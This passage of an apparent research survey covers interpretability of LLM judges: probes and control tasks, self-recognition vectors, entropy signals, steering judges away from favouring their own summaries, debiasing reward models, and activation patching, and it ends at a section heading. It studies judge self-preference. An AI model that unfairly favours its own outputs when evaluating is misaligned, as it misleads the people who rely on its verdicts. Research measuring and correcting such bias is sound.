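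A probe's high accuracy on new texts shows that the activations contain information about authorship, but not that the model uses it. *LLM Self-Recognition* (Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder, 2026) provides an example. Two copies of the same model wrote texts, each with a different random vector added to its activations. The researchers then ran an unaltered copy on the texts and trained a small neural network on that copy's activations. For Llama-3.1-8B, the network identified which copy had written a text about 99% of the time. The unaltered model had no reason to learn about these vectors, so it is very unlikely to use the information.

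### Control tasks

A probe can also learn a task from its training examples without relying on the information researchers are looking for. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied this problem with probes that label words as nouns, verbs and other parts of speech. Many words nearly always have the same label, so a probe that can identify a word from its vector could memorise the word's usual label, even if the vector contained no grammatical information.

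Their *control task* gives each word a random label and keeps that label wherever the word occurs. The model can't have learned these labels, so a probe should succeed only by memorising them. *Selectivity* is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
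| Neural network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the largest one is so good at memorising that its accuracy is weak evidence of what the activations encode. This is a good reason to prefer linear probes. Selectivity can also change which layer seems most informative. In the model that Hewitt and Liang studied, the first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than the second (97.2% versus 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 versus 31.4 points).

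Later researchers disputed parts of the method. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that fixed random labels create a trivial memory task that does not resemble natural language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on the control task can come only from the probe. Under that assumption, its own probe's score of 74.5% on such a task would make it the least selective in the study, although other tests had suggested the opposite.

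Controls work best when they target a specific shortcut a probe could use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which activation vectors from a model's reasoning would work when copied into another run. Vectors from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could have scored well just by detecting position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among vectors from the same position. The real probes beat these controls by an average of 0.28 AUC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

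Random labels are a less useful control for authorship probes, because each text normally appears only once and memorising its label doesn't help with new texts. The probe is more likely to rely on length, tone and other signs that any language model wrote the text. A better control is to test the probe on texts by a different model. If it labels them as the first model's own, it has learned to detect something broader than authorship.

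### A self-recognition vector in Llama-3-8B-Instruct

The most detailed study of authorship in a model's activations is *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2024). Its second author, Nina Panickssery, is not the Panickssery who led the study of news summaries. The researchers first showed the model one text at a time, along with the article and instructions it was based on, and asked whether the model had written it. They paired each of the model's texts with a human one and counted the pair as correct if the model gave "Yes" a higher probability after its own text than after the human one.

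| Texts | Chat model | Base model |
|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail (news summaries) | 57.2% | 50.0% |
| XSum (one-sentence news summaries) | 61.0% | 50.3% |
| Dolly (summaries and extracts from Wikipedia) | 52.3% | 49.5% |
| SAD (continuations of varied texts) | 65.8% | 48.5% |

The chat model did better than chance on every dataset except Dolly, where its accuracy of 52.3% was within the margin of error. The base model, which had no chat training, performed at chance. Ackerman and Panickssery conclude that the chat model probably learned during chat training what its own writing is like. The accuracy measure is lenient, though, because a model that answered "No" to both texts would be counted as correct if it was slightly less sure of that answer for its own text.

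To find a direction related to these answers, the researchers used a multiple-choice version of the question, with options such as "Me" and "Someone else". They kept 290 pairs of texts on which the model had answered correctly for both its own text and the human one. At each layer, they subtracted the average activations for human texts from the average for the model's texts and scaled the result to length 1:

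v = (mean h for own texts − mean h for human texts) / length of the difference

This method uses the same kind of labelled data as a probe, but takes the difference between two averages instead of fitting weights. The researchers balanced the answers between the letters A and B and removed directions linked to particular outputs, such as "Yes" and "No".

The researchers kept only correct answers, so every text the model had written was also one it was about to claim as its own. The vector could therefore represent who wrote the text, the decision to claim it, or a mixture of the two. A method for translating activations into words linked one end of the vector to "my", "I" and "match", and the other to "their", "different" and "other".

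A *steering vector* is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Adding 3 to 6 times the self-recognition vector at layers 14 to 16, near the middle of the model's 32 layers, could make the model claim to have written every text, and subtracting the vector could make it deny having written any. Adding the vector at layer 16 had no effect on an unrelated yes-or-no question about people's names, so the vector wasn't just making the model more agreeable.

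The vector had some side effects. When the researchers asked for the Roman numeral for one and offered "A) V" and "B) I", the model normally answered B, but it answered A when they added the vector. The vector evidently retained some bias toward the letter A, so anyone using it on a judge that answers with A or B would have to balance the letter assignments carefully.

### Removing the vector and colouring a text

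Steering shows that a vector can change the model's answers, but a strong enough push in many directions might do that. To test whether the model normally relies on this one, Ackerman and Panickssery removed it from the activations at layer 16:

h → h − (h · v) v

Removing a component or direction in this way is called *ablation*. Ablating the direction lowered the model's claims of authorship from about 50% to under 30% on three datasets, and had no effect on unrelated tasks or on the base model. This is good evidence that the chat model uses the direction when it claims to have written a text.

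The fall in claimed authorship after the ablation is weaker evidence that the model uses the direction to recognise its own writing, because the reported figure combines texts by the model and by people. Suppose the model claimed 58% of its own texts and 42% of human ones before the ablation, and 36% and 20% afterwards. The overall rate would fall from 50% to 28%, but the gap between the two groups would still be 16 points.

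In a more direct test, Ackerman and Panickssery removed the vector from the tokens of the text being judged. When the model judged single texts, this made it less confident in the correct answer in 55.6% of trials on SAD and 58.1% on a set of questions and answers from Quora. A figure of 50% would mean no effect, so the vector contributes to recognition, but only slightly. They had not expected a vector built from a few hundred short texts to capture everything that distinguishes the model's writing.

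They also tried *colouring* a text, which means adding the vector to each of its tokens while leaving the answer token alone. The model became more likely to claim the text when they added the vector and less likely when they subtracted it. Colouring also worked when the model had to say which of two texts it had written. The answer in that test is only "1" or "2", so the vector can't have worked by making the word "Yes" or "Me" more likely.

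In unaltered runs, the model was more likely to claim one of its own texts when that text activated the vector more strongly (correlations of 0.108 on SAD and 0.154 on the Quora data). It was also less likely to deny writing a human text when that text activated the vector more strongly (−0.125 on SAD and −0.141 on the Quora data). All four correlations fit the researchers' account, but each explains only 1% to 2% of the variation in the answers.

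The base model's own texts also activated the vector more than human texts did, but these activations did not correlate with its answers. The model had some information about authorship but did not use it to answer the question.

### Written by me or by a chat assistant

Ackerman and Panickssery built their vector by comparing the model's texts with human ones. Other chat assistants' texts might differ from human texts in the same way, so the vector may represent "written by a chat assistant" rather than "written by me".

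Their results on length support this alternative. When the model had to pick its own text from a pair, it did well on most datasets, whether the other text was by a person or another model. But its summaries of news articles were typically about 1.5 times as long as the human ones, and it used length as a clue. After the researchers cut all the texts to the same length, the model could still tell its own texts from human ones, but it largely lost the ability to tell them from those of other chat models.

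A chat model that identifies long summaries as its own could have a real form of self-knowledge. The base model also used length but wrongly attributed longer texts to others, so chat training may have taught the chat model what its own answers are like. However, many chat models write long answers, so a model that relies on length will easily mistake their texts for its own.

The texts that activated the vector most strongly were cheerful and conversational, the kind any chat assistant could have written. One reassured readers who felt they had lost control of their personal lives. The texts at the other extreme were technical or unfriendly, and few chat assistants would write them. One was an irritated forum post telling someone to stop replying.

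Other models' activations do contain some more specific information. *Cognitive Surgery* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used the final-layer activations of Qwen3-8B to separate Qwen's texts from those of one other source at a time. The method was 99.5% accurate against human texts and 94.3% against ChatGPT's, but only 65.7% against Llama's. Qwen's own yes-or-no answers were less than 50% accurate in all these comparisons. The pattern was different for Llama-3.1-8B, whose texts the method separated from ChatGPT's (76.1%) more accurately than from human ones (67.3%). The method also used labelled examples from both sources in each comparison, which a judge wouldn't normally have.

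### Activation signatures and perplexity

Perplexity is a possible clue to authorship, because a model's own text is usually predictable to it. Ardoin and colleagues tested whether activations contain information about authorship that perplexity doesn't. They took 8,192 BBC articles with human summaries, had each model write its own summaries, and trained a linear classifier to distinguish the two using the model's activations, averaged over all tokens. The baseline classified the summaries by perplexity alone. The table gives the AUC for each method, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

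| Model | Activations, with the prompt | Perplexity, with the prompt | Activations, summary only | Perplexity, summary only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.48 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.32 |

When the model also received the article and the instructions, perplexity separated its summaries from the human ones almost perfectly. Without them, perplexity did no better than chance for Llama, and Ministral's own summaries tended to have higher perplexity than the human ones. The activations still separated the two groups, so they must contain information other than perplexity. A judge normally sees the article, so both perplexity and this other information may be available to it.

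Length and simple formatting don't explain the classifier's success. Llama's summaries averaged 31.0 tokens and the human ones 25.7, but when Ardoin and colleagues removed capitals and punctuation and kept only the pairs closest in length, accuracy changed by less than half a percentage point in every news category.

The researchers call this ability self-recognition, but their classifier for Llama-3.1-8B mostly detects machine-written text. It was 98.0% accurate on Llama's own summaries and 98.7% accurate when Ministral's summaries replaced them, so it must have labelled almost all of Ministral's summaries as Llama's. The classifier trained on Ministral's activations was more specific. Its accuracy fell from 99.9% on Ministral's own summaries to between 77% and 81% on those by three Llama models.

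A model may not use perplexity to recognize its own text, even when perplexity is an excellent clue. In Ackerman and Panickssery's paired tests, Llama-3-8B-Instruct would have been right in 99% of SAD pairs if it had always chosen the text with lower perplexity over the human text, but it was less accurate than that. Across all datasets and comparison authors, correlations between perplexity and the model's claims of authorship never exceeded 0.16, and most had the opposite sign to the one expected if the model claimed more predictable text.

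### Entropy while reading one's own text

Some evidence does point to information about a particular model's text, beyond the general style of chat assistants. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) measured how uncertain models are about each next token as they read. They used entropy, as Roytburg and colleagues did for judges' choices, but calculated it over the whole vocabulary and with natural logarithms. Unlike perplexity, which depends on the tokens in the text, entropy depends only on how widely the model spreads its predictions. If a model gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each, the entropy is 0.69 whichever comes next.

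Five chat models from different developers answered the same 20 prompts, and each then read all the answers. Every model had lower entropy on its own answers than on any other model's. In a further comparison by size, the difference was absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest in those with about 70 billion. The base version of Llama-3.1-70B showed almost no difference on the same texts. Large chat models therefore seem to process their own text differently from other assistants', even if they can't report who wrote it.

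G. and Lindsey also tested whether Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct could report that someone had inserted the beginning of its answer. It often could, apparently by comparing the answer with the topic it had intended to write about. The researchers could reverse its verdict by replacing its stored information about the user's request. Replacing only the part related to entropy and surprise had no effect, while replacing the rest had the full effect. They suggest that familiarity and explicit recognition may depend on separate mechanisms, which could explain why perplexity predicted authorship claims so poorly in Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

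*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes that models might recognise their outputs by comparing them with their earlier intentions. This is unlikely to explain how a judge model recognises its own text, because the judge usually reads the finished text in a new prompt, with no stored intentions from when it wrote it.

### The Assistant persona

*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (G., 2026) studied explicit claims of authorship in the same 70-billion-parameter model. The model wrote one-sentence news summaries as its usual assistant self and as various characters. It then returned to its usual role and judged whether it had written each summary. The table gives the average probability of claiming authorship.

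| Text | Probability of claiming it |
|---|---|
| The model's own summaries, as the usual assistant | 0.85–0.88 |
| Its summaries as a librarian | 0.89 |
| Its summaries as a pirate | 0.05 |
| Human summaries | Near 0 |
| Famous texts it had memorised | Near 0 |

The same model wrote both the librarian's and the pirate's summaries, yet it identified only the librarian's as its own. It also confidently attributed its base version's summaries to itself. G. concludes that the model is recognising the Assistant, the character that chat training creates, rather than itself. This strongly supports the doubt about the Llama-3-8B vector, although a model might recognise the Assistant in general and also detect some habits of its own version.

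Entropy predicted these claims well. For each character, G. calculated the entropy gap

ΔH = H(usual assistant reading the text) − H(character reading the text)

For example, if the assistant's predictions have an average entropy of 1.2 on the pirate's summaries and the pirate's own predictions have an average entropy of 0.7, the gap is 0.5. Across 22 characters, the assistant claimed a character's text less often when this gap was larger, with a correlation of −0.81.

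However, low entropy alone does not make the model claim a text as its own. The model had very low entropy on memorised passages, such as Shakespeare and the Declaration of Independence, but almost never claimed them. One explanation is that it can identify their authors, since G. found that the model is very good at identifying famous authors.

G. also suggests that the model compares two hypotheses about who wrote a text x:

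ln P(x if the assistant wrote it) − ln P(x if someone else wrote it)

A memorised passage is highly predictable under both hypotheses, so the difference in predictability is close to zero and provides no evidence that the assistant wrote it. The pirate's summaries are more predictable if a pirate wrote them, which is evidence that the assistant did not. This could explain both results, but G. did not test it directly. When the model judged texts in the role of a distinctive character, its claims of authorship were best predicted by comparing that character's entropy with the assistant's. G. found no equivalent comparison for the assistant itself, even with the base model.

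### Why steering worked outside the candidate text

To test whether entropy affects these claims, G. found the main direction along which activations change as the model becomes less certain about the next token. Steering activations along this direction changed the model's claims for 20 of its own summaries and 20 human ones. The effect depended heavily on which tokens G. steered. Without steering, the average probability of a claim was 0.85 for the model's summaries and 0.16 for the human ones.

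| Tokens steered | Strong push towards low entropy | Strong push towards high entropy |
|---|---|---|
| All tokens | About 0.99 for both groups | About 0.05 for both groups |
| Only tokens before the summary | Rises to 0.71 for human summaries, changes little for the model's own | Falls |
| Only the summary | Falls to 0.06 for the model's own, stays low for human ones | Falls to 0.06 for the model's own, stays low for human ones |

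The model labeled fewer texts as its own when G. lowered entropy within the summary, and also when G. raised it. If the labels depended on the model's uncertainty within the summary, lowering entropy there should have made it label more texts as its own. Altering the instructions before the summary had the expected effect, even though those tokens contain nothing about who wrote the summary.

According to G., the direction mostly represents a running average of uncertainty over the preceding context. The part of the direction related to this average produced about 90% of the effect. The model could build up this information before it reaches the summary and use it when it decides. Attention carries information forwards, so changing the instructions can affect how the model processes both the summary and the question about it.

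The fall in both directions when only the summary changed may simply mean that a strong push distorts the model's representation of the text until it no longer resembles anything the model would write. Steering the instructions may also make the model more willing to claim any text, since claims rose mainly for human summaries. Neither effect would show how the model normally recognises its own writing. G. also found that no single direction tested correlated above about 0.6 with the model's claims, and suspects that recognition depends on several overlapping signals.

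This result doesn't contradict the colouring experiment, where altering the text itself worked. Ackerman and Panickssery's vector came from correct claims and denials of authorship, while G.'s came from differences in entropy. The two vectors may represent quite different things, and the models also differ in size and version.

### From claims of authorship to choices of quality

All these experiments test whether a model labels a text as its own, not which text it chooses as better. A model could use information about authorship for the first task but not the second.

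Some evidence suggests that models work out authorship only when asked. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, activation of the vector at the answer token became strongly correlated with claims of authorship between layers 14 and 16, but not when the researchers left out the markers that format a conversation. In the 70-billion-parameter model, G. and Lindsey could reverse the verdict about an inserted beginning by changing activations as late as when the model started to assess its answer. The comparison therefore seems to happen just before the model reports it. A judge asked only which summary is better may never make such a comparison. The difference in entropy appears even without a question about authorship, so it could affect a judge's choices through familiarity alone.

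Models also tend to prefer machine-written text, largely regardless of which model wrote it. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which five models chose between human and model-written descriptions of products, research papers and films. The models often preferred the machine-written versions, and all five chose GPT-4's product descriptions 77% to 95% of the time. After accounting for how appealing each writer's texts were and how much each judge favoured machine text, models chose their own descriptions only 1.9 percentage points more often than expected (95% confidence interval −0.8 to 4.6).

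This would be expected if models respond to the style of chat assistants in general. The experiment would very probably have detected an own-text advantage of 5 points, but could easily have missed one of 2 points. Models also did not choose directly between their own text and another model's, which is the comparison used in most studies of self-preference.

Recognition could still influence a judge's choices, since *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* found that judges respond to stated authorship, and Mahbub and Feng found that recognition and self-preference rose together after paraphrasing. To test whether judges act on authorship they have detected themselves, researchers would have to alter authorship-related activations while a judge assesses quality, and measure whether its preference score for its own text changes.

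## Steering a judge away from its own summaries

If something in a judge's activations makes it favour its own text, changing those activations during a comparison should change its choice. *Breaking the Mirror* (Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested this with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The model wrote one-sentence summaries of 1,000 XSum news articles and compared them with GPT-3.5's. Steering reversed up to 97% of its unjustified choices of its own summary, but it also reversed many correct choices.

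### Sorting the choices and building the vectors

Phi-4, DeepSeek V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet voted on which summary in each pair was better, and the majority vote became the gold label. The researchers ran every comparison in both orders and discarded pairs in which the verdict changed with the order. They then sorted the judge's choices into illegitimate self-preference, legitimate self-preference and *unbiased agreement*, in which GPT-3.5's summary was both the judge's choice and the gold label.

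In the unlabelled condition, the prompt did not identify who had written the summaries. In the labelled condition, it marked them as "your response" and "other model's response". The published labelled prompt also included an instruction for the judge to consider its own writing preferences, which comes close to asking it to choose its own summary.

Barzdukas and colleagues built steering vectors in two ways. *Contrastive activation addition* takes the difference between two averages:

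v = mean h (unbiased choices) − mean h (biased choices)

Here h is the activation vector at a chosen layer, recorded over the last ten tokens of the prompt and the judge's answer. Adding v should make the judge behave more as it does when unbiased.

The other method starts with an arbitrary vector and adjusts it by gradient descent to minimise

L = −ln P(desired answer) − ln(1 − P(biased answer))

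where both probabilities are calculated with the vector added. The training examples were the fifth of the illegitimate cases in which the judge favoured its own summary most strongly. In each one, the desired answer was GPT-3.5's summary. If the two answers take up all the probability, 1 − P(biased answer) equals P(desired answer), and the loss becomes −2 ln P(GPT-3.5's summary). The method then simply looks for a vector that makes the judge choose the other model's summary.

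### What the vectors changed

The researchers compared the vectors with a prompt that warned the judge about self-preference and with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which retrained the judge on the gold labels. The table gives the share of choices each method reversed.

| Method | Illegitimate choices of own summary | Legitimate choices of own summary | Correct choices of the other summary |
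|---|---|---|---|
| Warning in the prompt | 0% | 100% | 88% |
| DPO | 49% | 11% | 8% |
| Optimised vector, labelled | 23% | 78% | 83% |
| Mean-difference vector, labelled | 97% | 93% | 20% |
| Optimised vector, unlabelled | 97% | 47% | 50% |
| Mean-difference vector, unlabelled | 97% | 87% | 23% |

The first row is almost certainly wrong as published. A warning about self-preference is unlikely to reverse every legitimate choice and no illegitimate ones, so the 100% and 88% are probably the shares of choices that stayed the same. The 78% and 83% for the labelled optimised vector may have the same problem. The mean-difference results are safer to interpret because the researchers also describe them in the text as high reversal rates for legitimate choices and low rates for agreement.

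The gold labels are least reliable for illegitimate self-preference. People checked 283 of the labels and agreed with 84.7% of those for legitimate self-preference and 90.5% for unbiased agreement, but only 43.8% for illegitimate self-preference. So people sided with the judge in most of the checked cases labeled as bias. Given the overall agreement of 80.2%, this group contained only about 31 to 62 of the 283 cases.

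Even if the gold labels are correct, the mean-difference vectors probably made the judge worse. Suppose 100 comparisons contain 20 illegitimate choices, 40 legitimate ones and 40 cases of unbiased agreement, which is consistent with the human check. The judge starts with 80 correct verdicts. The unlabelled mean-difference vector corrects 19 of the illegitimate choices but preserves only 5 of the legitimate ones and 31 of the agreements, for a total of 55 correct verdicts, compared with 82 for DPO.

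With the unlabelled optimised vector, the judge in the same example would give 61 correct verdicts and choose its own summary 42 times, close to the 40 times it should. The researchers also count it as a success when the judge's average probability of choosing its own summary moves towards the gold average, but that average can be right even when many individual verdicts are wrong.

### A push towards the other summary

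The mean-difference vectors reversed nearly as many legitimate choices as illegitimate ones. Removing the bias alone would reverse the illegitimate choices and leave the legitimate ones unchanged. Suppose the judge's preference score for its own summary is 0.90, with 0.50 from quality and 0.40 from bias. Without the bias, the score is 0.50 and the judge still chooses its own summary. If quality instead contributed −0.20, removing the bias would lower the score from 0.20 to −0.20 and reverse the choice. A vector that reverses both choices either lowers the score by more than the bias or is unrelated to the bias.

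Because of how the researchers built the vector, it probably pushes the judge away from its own summaries in general, not only when the judge is biased. In every biased example, the judge chose its own summary. If the unbiased examples were cases of agreement, the judge chose the other summary in all of them, so the difference between the two groups' average activations reflects which summary the judge chose as well as any bias. Adding cases where the judge legitimately chose its own summary to the unbiased group would weaken this effect but not remove it. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) found across several tasks that effective steering signals mostly reflect what the model is about to do. Activations recorded around the answer are an obvious source of such a signal.

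Barzdukas and colleagues instead suggest that the side effects occur because self-preference involves several directions, or is represented nonlinearly, so one vector can't remove only the illegitimate part. They may be right, but a single direction for "choose the other summary" would also reverse both legitimate and illegitimate self-preference. Mean-difference vectors can also work poorly when the differences between individual training examples point in inconsistent directions, according to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026).

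The order of the summaries could also explain much of the pattern. The researchers acknowledge that order effects interfered with the mean-difference vectors in particular, despite their filtering, and recommend scoring summaries individually in future. If a vector only pushed the judge towards answering "2", and the judge's own summary came first in 80% of the test prompts, the vector would reverse 80% of the judge's choices of its own summary and 20% of its choices of the other one. That is fairly close to the published results. The three example prompts in the paper all put the judge's summary first. If the test used both orders equally, this explanation fails. Reporting the reversals separately for each order would settle the question.

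A better contrast would compare the judge's activations when it wrongly chooses its own summary with its activations when it wrongly chooses an equally weak summary by someone else. The judge would choose the weaker text in both cases, so the difference in activations would be more likely to involve authorship or familiarity. Researchers could build a vector from this contrast using the substitutes in the evaluator quality baseline, which two of the study's authors, Roytburg and Bozoukov, later helped to develop.

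### Why successful steering does not show normal use

Even a vector that reversed only illegitimate choices might not be part of how the judge normally reaches its verdict. Adding a vector shows how later layers respond to it, but not whether the model produces anything similar on its own.

Shih, Winnicki and Darve measured how large this gap can be in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026). They gave a Qwen model examples of converting verbs to the past tense and a Llama model examples of translating English into Spanish, but shuffled the answers among the examples. They then used steering to restore the correct behaviour. The vectors that worked were 77 times as large in Qwen, and 26 times in Llama, as the change that correct examples typically produced at the same layer. At full size, they had 54% of the effect of copying in activations from a correct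 run at every remaining layer in Qwen, and 82% in Llama. When the researchers shrank the vectors to the size of the typical change, the effect fell below 2%.

The vector's direction did not always matter much. In Qwen, three vectors from related sources worked slightly better than the intended one at the same size, though a random vector had a much weaker effect. In Llama, only the intended vector had a substantial effect.

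The size problem may not apply to *Breaking the Mirror*, whose main results use a multiplier of 0.1. According to the formula, this would add only a tenth of the average difference between biased and unbiased choices. But Barzdukas and colleagues report no comparison with random vectors of the same size, so it isn't clear how much of the effect depends on the direction.

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, raise a further problem, using the same Llama model. Later layers ignore some changes to the activations, at least approximately. If J is the matrix that converts a small change in activations into a change in the output, and u is a direction for which Ju = 0, then

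J(v + u) = Jv

so v and v + u have the same effect on the output, and behaviour alone can't show which of them the model uses. The experiments support this less strongly than the algebra does. Two vectors for sentiment pointed in largely opposite directions (a cosine of −0.54) and gave similar results, but that could also happen if both were too weak to do much.

Shih and colleagues also give an example of better evidence. They trained models to track a hidden state through a series of moves, writing it down after each one. They then altered the models' internal representation of the state but left the written text unchanged. The models applied the next move to the altered state in 80% of cases in one version of the task and 91% in another, compared with about 2% after random edits of the same kind. When they changed the next move, the answer changed accordingly, so the edit had not simply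 inserted an answer.

A similar test for a judge would be to ask which summary is *worse*. If a vector lowers the judge's assessment of its own summary, the judge should name that summary more often. If the vector only pushes the judge towards answering with the other summary, it should name the other one whether asked which is better or which is worse.

### Ablation and dose-response tests

Ablation comes closer to testing normal use because it removes something already present in the activations, but Barzdukas and colleagues did not try it. Ackerman and Panickssery ablated their self-recognition vector, but they measured the effect on claims of authorship, not on judgments of quality.

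Among other interventions, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, ablated directions linked to length in 41 judges. Their measure of length bias went from 0.41 to −0.11, a slight overcorrection, while the judges' agreement with human labels stayed the same. Steering along bias directions reversed about 67% of verdicts. The researchers consider it established that activations contain some information and that changing them affects the verdict, but not that the judge used the information to reach its verdict.

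One problem with ablating a direction is that zero may not be a neutral value. Suppose the activation along a direction averages 3.0 in ordinary comparisons and 3.5 in biased ones. Ablation sets both to 0, a much larger change than the 0.5 difference between them. Setting the activation to 3.0 instead would remove the difference with much less disruption.

A dose-response test varies the strength of the vector. As the strength increases, a vector that targets bias should start reversing illegitimate choices well before legitimate ones. A vector that pushes equally against both kinds of choice could produce the same order if illegitimate choices tend to be closer calls, so researchers would need to compare cases with equal starting preference scores. If a legitimate and an illegitimate choice both start at 0.90 and reverse at the same strength, the vector doesn't distinguish between them.

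Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) combined steering with several such checks in *Inside the Unfair Judge*. Their judges scored individual answers from 1 to 10. The researchers added cues, such as a note that most reviewers had found the answer unhelpful, and built a vector from the resulting change in activations. Adding the vector to an answer without the cue reproduced the lower score that the cue had caused, and subtracting it from an answer with the cue returned the score to near normal. They limited the steering strength so that at least 93% of the outputs remained valid and the answers kept roughly the same ranking.

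Random vectors of the same length had much less effect. Vectors for the wrong type of bias had less than half the effect of the right ones, but still about three to four times the effect of random ones. This suggests that the vectors share a component. It could be a general push towards low scores, because the researchers built the vectors from cases in which the score had changed by at least two points. Xu and colleagues claim only that the directions are sufficient to change scores, not that judges normally use them.

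### Suppressing style in reward models

Reward models are easier to test for side effects, because researchers can give two answers the same formatting and check whether the model still scores the better one higher. The benchmark RM-Bench does this in its Normal comparisons. In its Easy comparisons the correct answer has more elaborate formatting, and in its Hard comparisons the incorrect answer does. Removing a preference for elaborate formatting should lower Easy accuracy, raise Hard accuracy and leave Normal accuracy unchanged.

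In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) generated 500 pairs of answers with identical wording, one formatted with headings, lists or bold text and the other plain. They used existing sparse autoencoders to find ten features that responded strongly and consistently to the formatting. While the reward model read an answer, they set these features to zero and converted the remaining features back into activations.

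Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, looked for individual neurons whose activity correlated with length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold text or word overlap with the prompt. They fixed each one at its median value. If m(x) stands for these neurons' activations on answer x, the ordinary comparison is

r(x₁, m(x₁)) − r(x₂, m(x₂))

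and the new one is

r(x₁, m*) − r(x₂, m*)

where m* contains the medians. In causal terms, the total effect of switching answers becomes a *controlled direct effect*, which excludes anything that passes through these neurons. This removes only style if the neurons carry only style, and a correlation can't guarantee that. A neuron that responds to length may also respond to thoroughness.

The table shows the change in accuracy on RM-Bench, in percentage points. The SteerRM results are averages over six reward models. Sun and colleagues also tested an alternative, plain subtraction, on the same six models. This method subtracts the average difference between activations for formatted and plain text.

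| Intervention | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| SteerRM | −5.1 | −1.0 | +7.3 |
| Plain subtraction | −46.5 | −22.0 | +14.6 |
| Median neurons, GRM (2B) | −0.5 | +0.4 | +1.9 |
| Median neurons, FsfairX (7B) | +0.5 | 0.0 | −0.8 |

SteerRM shows the expected pattern, with only a small loss on Normal comparisons, but the correction is far from complete. The gap between Easy and Hard accuracy narrowed only from 41.9 to 29.5 points. A dose-response test on one reward model supports the interpretation. As Sun and colleagues suppressed more features, from 5 to 50, Easy and Hard accuracy converged while Normal accuracy stayed between 74.0% and 74.9%. The same features were less specific in other models. Suppressing them in Tulu lowered its Normal accuracy from 73.8% to 63.4%.

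Plain subtraction failed, and Sun and colleagues conclude from this that a sparse autoencoder is necessary. But they subtracted the same vector from both answers, which is a strange way to remove a difference between them. If the score depended linearly on the activations, this would shift both scores equally and leave the preference unchanged, so the large effects must come from pushing the model into unusual states. Projecting a direction out instead removes more from an answer that has more of it. Fein and colleagues used projection to reduce length, uncertainty and position biases in reward models without significantly lowering accuracy on RewardBench2.

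Shinoda and colleagues emphasise that their method avoids the usual loss of accuracy on Easy comparisons. For FsfairX, however, it seems to have done so by changing very little. They edited only 0.085% of that model's neurons, compared with 1.7% for GRM. On RewardBench comparisons where the better answer was shorter, FsfairX's accuracy rose from 77.9% to 78.0%, while a simple length penalty raised it to 85.1%.

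The edited reward models were nevertheless somewhat better at choosing training data. Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached a length-controlled win rate of 41.9% on AlpacaEval when trained on the edited GRM's choices, up from 37.5% with the original. Editing FsfairX raised the rate from 37.8% to 39.5%. A reduced length bias can't explain the FsfairX result, because the edited model preferred the longer answer slightly more often than before (63.4%, up from 63.2%).

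Self-preference may be harder to suppress than formatting, since Fein and colleagues found preferences for particular models' styles that projection did not remove. Any attempt would also need an equivalent of the Normal comparisons, which could be pairs of summaries by two other models. A vector that removes only self-preference should leave the judge's verdicts on these pairs unchanged.

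## Tracing the circuit behind a verdict

A *circuit* is a small set of connected model components that causes a given behaviour. In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) traced circuits in five open models as the models judged grammar, logical consistency, similarity of meaning, helpfulness and the tone of reviews. They wanted to know why a judge's rating can conflict with its own yes-or-no answer. Researchers with suitable pairs of texts could use the same methods to study self-preference, which the paper did not cover.

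### Copying activations between two prompts

Circuit tracing builds on *activation patching*, which copies internal values from one run of a model into another. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in":

1. Run the model on the Colosseum prompt (the clean prompt) and save its activations.
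2. Run it on the Louvre prompt (the corrupted prompt), but overwrite one component's activations with the saved ones.
3. Measure how far the answer moves from "Paris" towards "Rome".
4. Repeat for every component of interest.

Suppose a judge rates a grammatical sentence 4.6 and an ungrammatical one 1.6. Copying one attention head's activations from the grammatical sentence's run into the ungrammatical sentence's run raises the lower rating to 2.5, which restores 0.9 of the 3.0-point gap, or 30%.

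Copying a component's clean activations into the corrupted run tests whether the component is sufficient to restore the verdict, while copying its corrupted activations into the clean run tests whether it is necessary. The results can differ when a verdict depends on more than one component. If it requires two heads, restoring only one does nothing, but corrupting either one destroys the verdict. If either head is enough, restoring one works and corrupting only one has no effect. Other components can also compensate for a damaged one. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which they made up for about 70% of the lost effect, so the damaged component looked much less important than it was.

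Patching finds only components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. Comparing "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Joe Biden is the leader of" can reveal components that process the name, but not those that recognise that the answer should be a country. Likewise, comparing two sentences that differ in grammar can show how a judge processes grammar, but not how it processes authorship.

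### Estimating the effect of a million connections

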